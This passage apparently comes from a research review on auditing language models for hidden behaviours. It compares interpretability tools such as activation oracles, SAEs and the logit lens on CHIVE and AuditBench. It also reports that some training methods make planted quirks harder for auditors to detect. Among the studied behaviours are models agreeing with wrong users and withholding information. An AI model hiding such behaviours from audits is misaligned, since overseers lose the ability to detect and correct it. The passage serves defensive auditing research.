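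Two of Karvonen and colleagues' cases show how the same inference can succeed or fail. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The descriptions did not mention this limitation, so the predictor inferred that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change nothing, and it was right.

In the other case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc", copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

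One explanation is that concept reading lacks the causal information, which would fit Guo and colleagues' proof about observational evidence. A feature for "max" and a feature for an upper limit can both be active whether or not the first influences the second. Finding that influence may require the weights or a circuit, which mechanism analysis would supply.

It is also possible that the activations contain the link but current tools fail to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training the tools on CHIVE's data might help, since it pairs behaviours with tested causes.

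CHIVE did not test mechanism analysis, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because the right answer is itself the result of an intervention, and a predictor who could intervene would in effect be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The results are therefore strong evidence against three ways of reading activations on this task, but not against combining them with a causal method.

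Gradients and attribution graphs might fit the rule, because a researcher can compute them from the original conversation and the weights. In *Pando*, gradients to the input words helped an investigator. But some of CHIVE's behaviours have no obvious target to trace. In one, the model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline, and no single next-word score captures that change.

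Some researchers defend activation-reading tools as a way to generate hypotheses rather than choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The test covers only four cases, and it starts from behaviours that someone has already noticed, so it doesn't cover auditing games, where noticing the behaviour is the whole task.

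### Several tools in one investigation

In practice, an investigator would use more than one tool. Barez and colleagues describe agents that can use probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal tracing as needed, but conclude that current mechanistic tools give such agents no clear gains. They base this conclusion on Karvonen and colleagues' results, so it does not independently confirm them. The evidence also does not cover combinations of tools, since each predictor in CHIVE had only one. AuditBench likewise added tools one at a time.

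AuditBench contains a hint that different tools could complement each other. The next table shows how often the agent found two of the behaviours, out of 64 runs each.

| Behaviour | Chat alone | With Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 | 41 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 | 37 |

Picking the better condition for each behaviour would give 101 successes in 128 runs, compared with 77 for chat alone and 78 with Petri. The agents with Petri could also chat as much as they liked, but they lost many of the successes that chat alone had achieved because they let one source replace the other. Both sources are behavioural, so this example provides no specific evidence about combining concept reading with mechanism analysis.

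### From planted to natural behaviour

Activation oracles and SAEs have done well in some auditing games but gave no uplift in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model. For example, if a model has learned to give clues about a secret word without saying it, an investigator can list the concepts active just as the model starts to reply and cross out any that appear in the conversation. The secret word is likely to be among the remaining concepts.

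This strategy depends on the planted concept being out of place. In the "randomNum" case, the cause is the word "max", which is in the prompt, so the investigator would have crossed it out. With natural behaviour, she usually finds many relevant concepts and needs to know which one caused the behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much an audit's success depends on the method used to train the model. They trained models with about a billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Four auditing tools, including activation oracles and the logit lens, still varied widely in how well they revealed the same quirk across models trained with different methods.

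Two training methods that were more realistic or less direct often made quirks harder to read. One mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. The other trained a fresh model on conversations with a model that already had the quirk, which usually made the quirk much harder to read. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

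Prompt-based tools can also benefit from the training method. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 83–87% of runs on AuditBench's document-trained models, which had learned it from raw text much like the text the tool gives them to continue. Its gains on transcript-trained models were modest and largely disappeared with KTO. The tool might be less likely to find a bad behaviour that a real model had acquired in some other way.

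Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which makes the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned to answer only yes or no. Their scores for general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation, which restored much of the lost ability, and ran nine tools on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability, so its poor result in *Pando* may be partly due to how those models were trained.

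Such damage also weakens the baseline of simply questioning the model. When Wang and colleagues asked one of the released models to explain a decision, it gave no reason, so questioning would have been easier for an internal tool to outperform than on an undamaged model. AuditBench initially had a related fault, because an error in the KTO data had trained models to keep writing after their own reply as if they were the user. Sheshadri and colleagues found this only when they scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for side effects. They then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.
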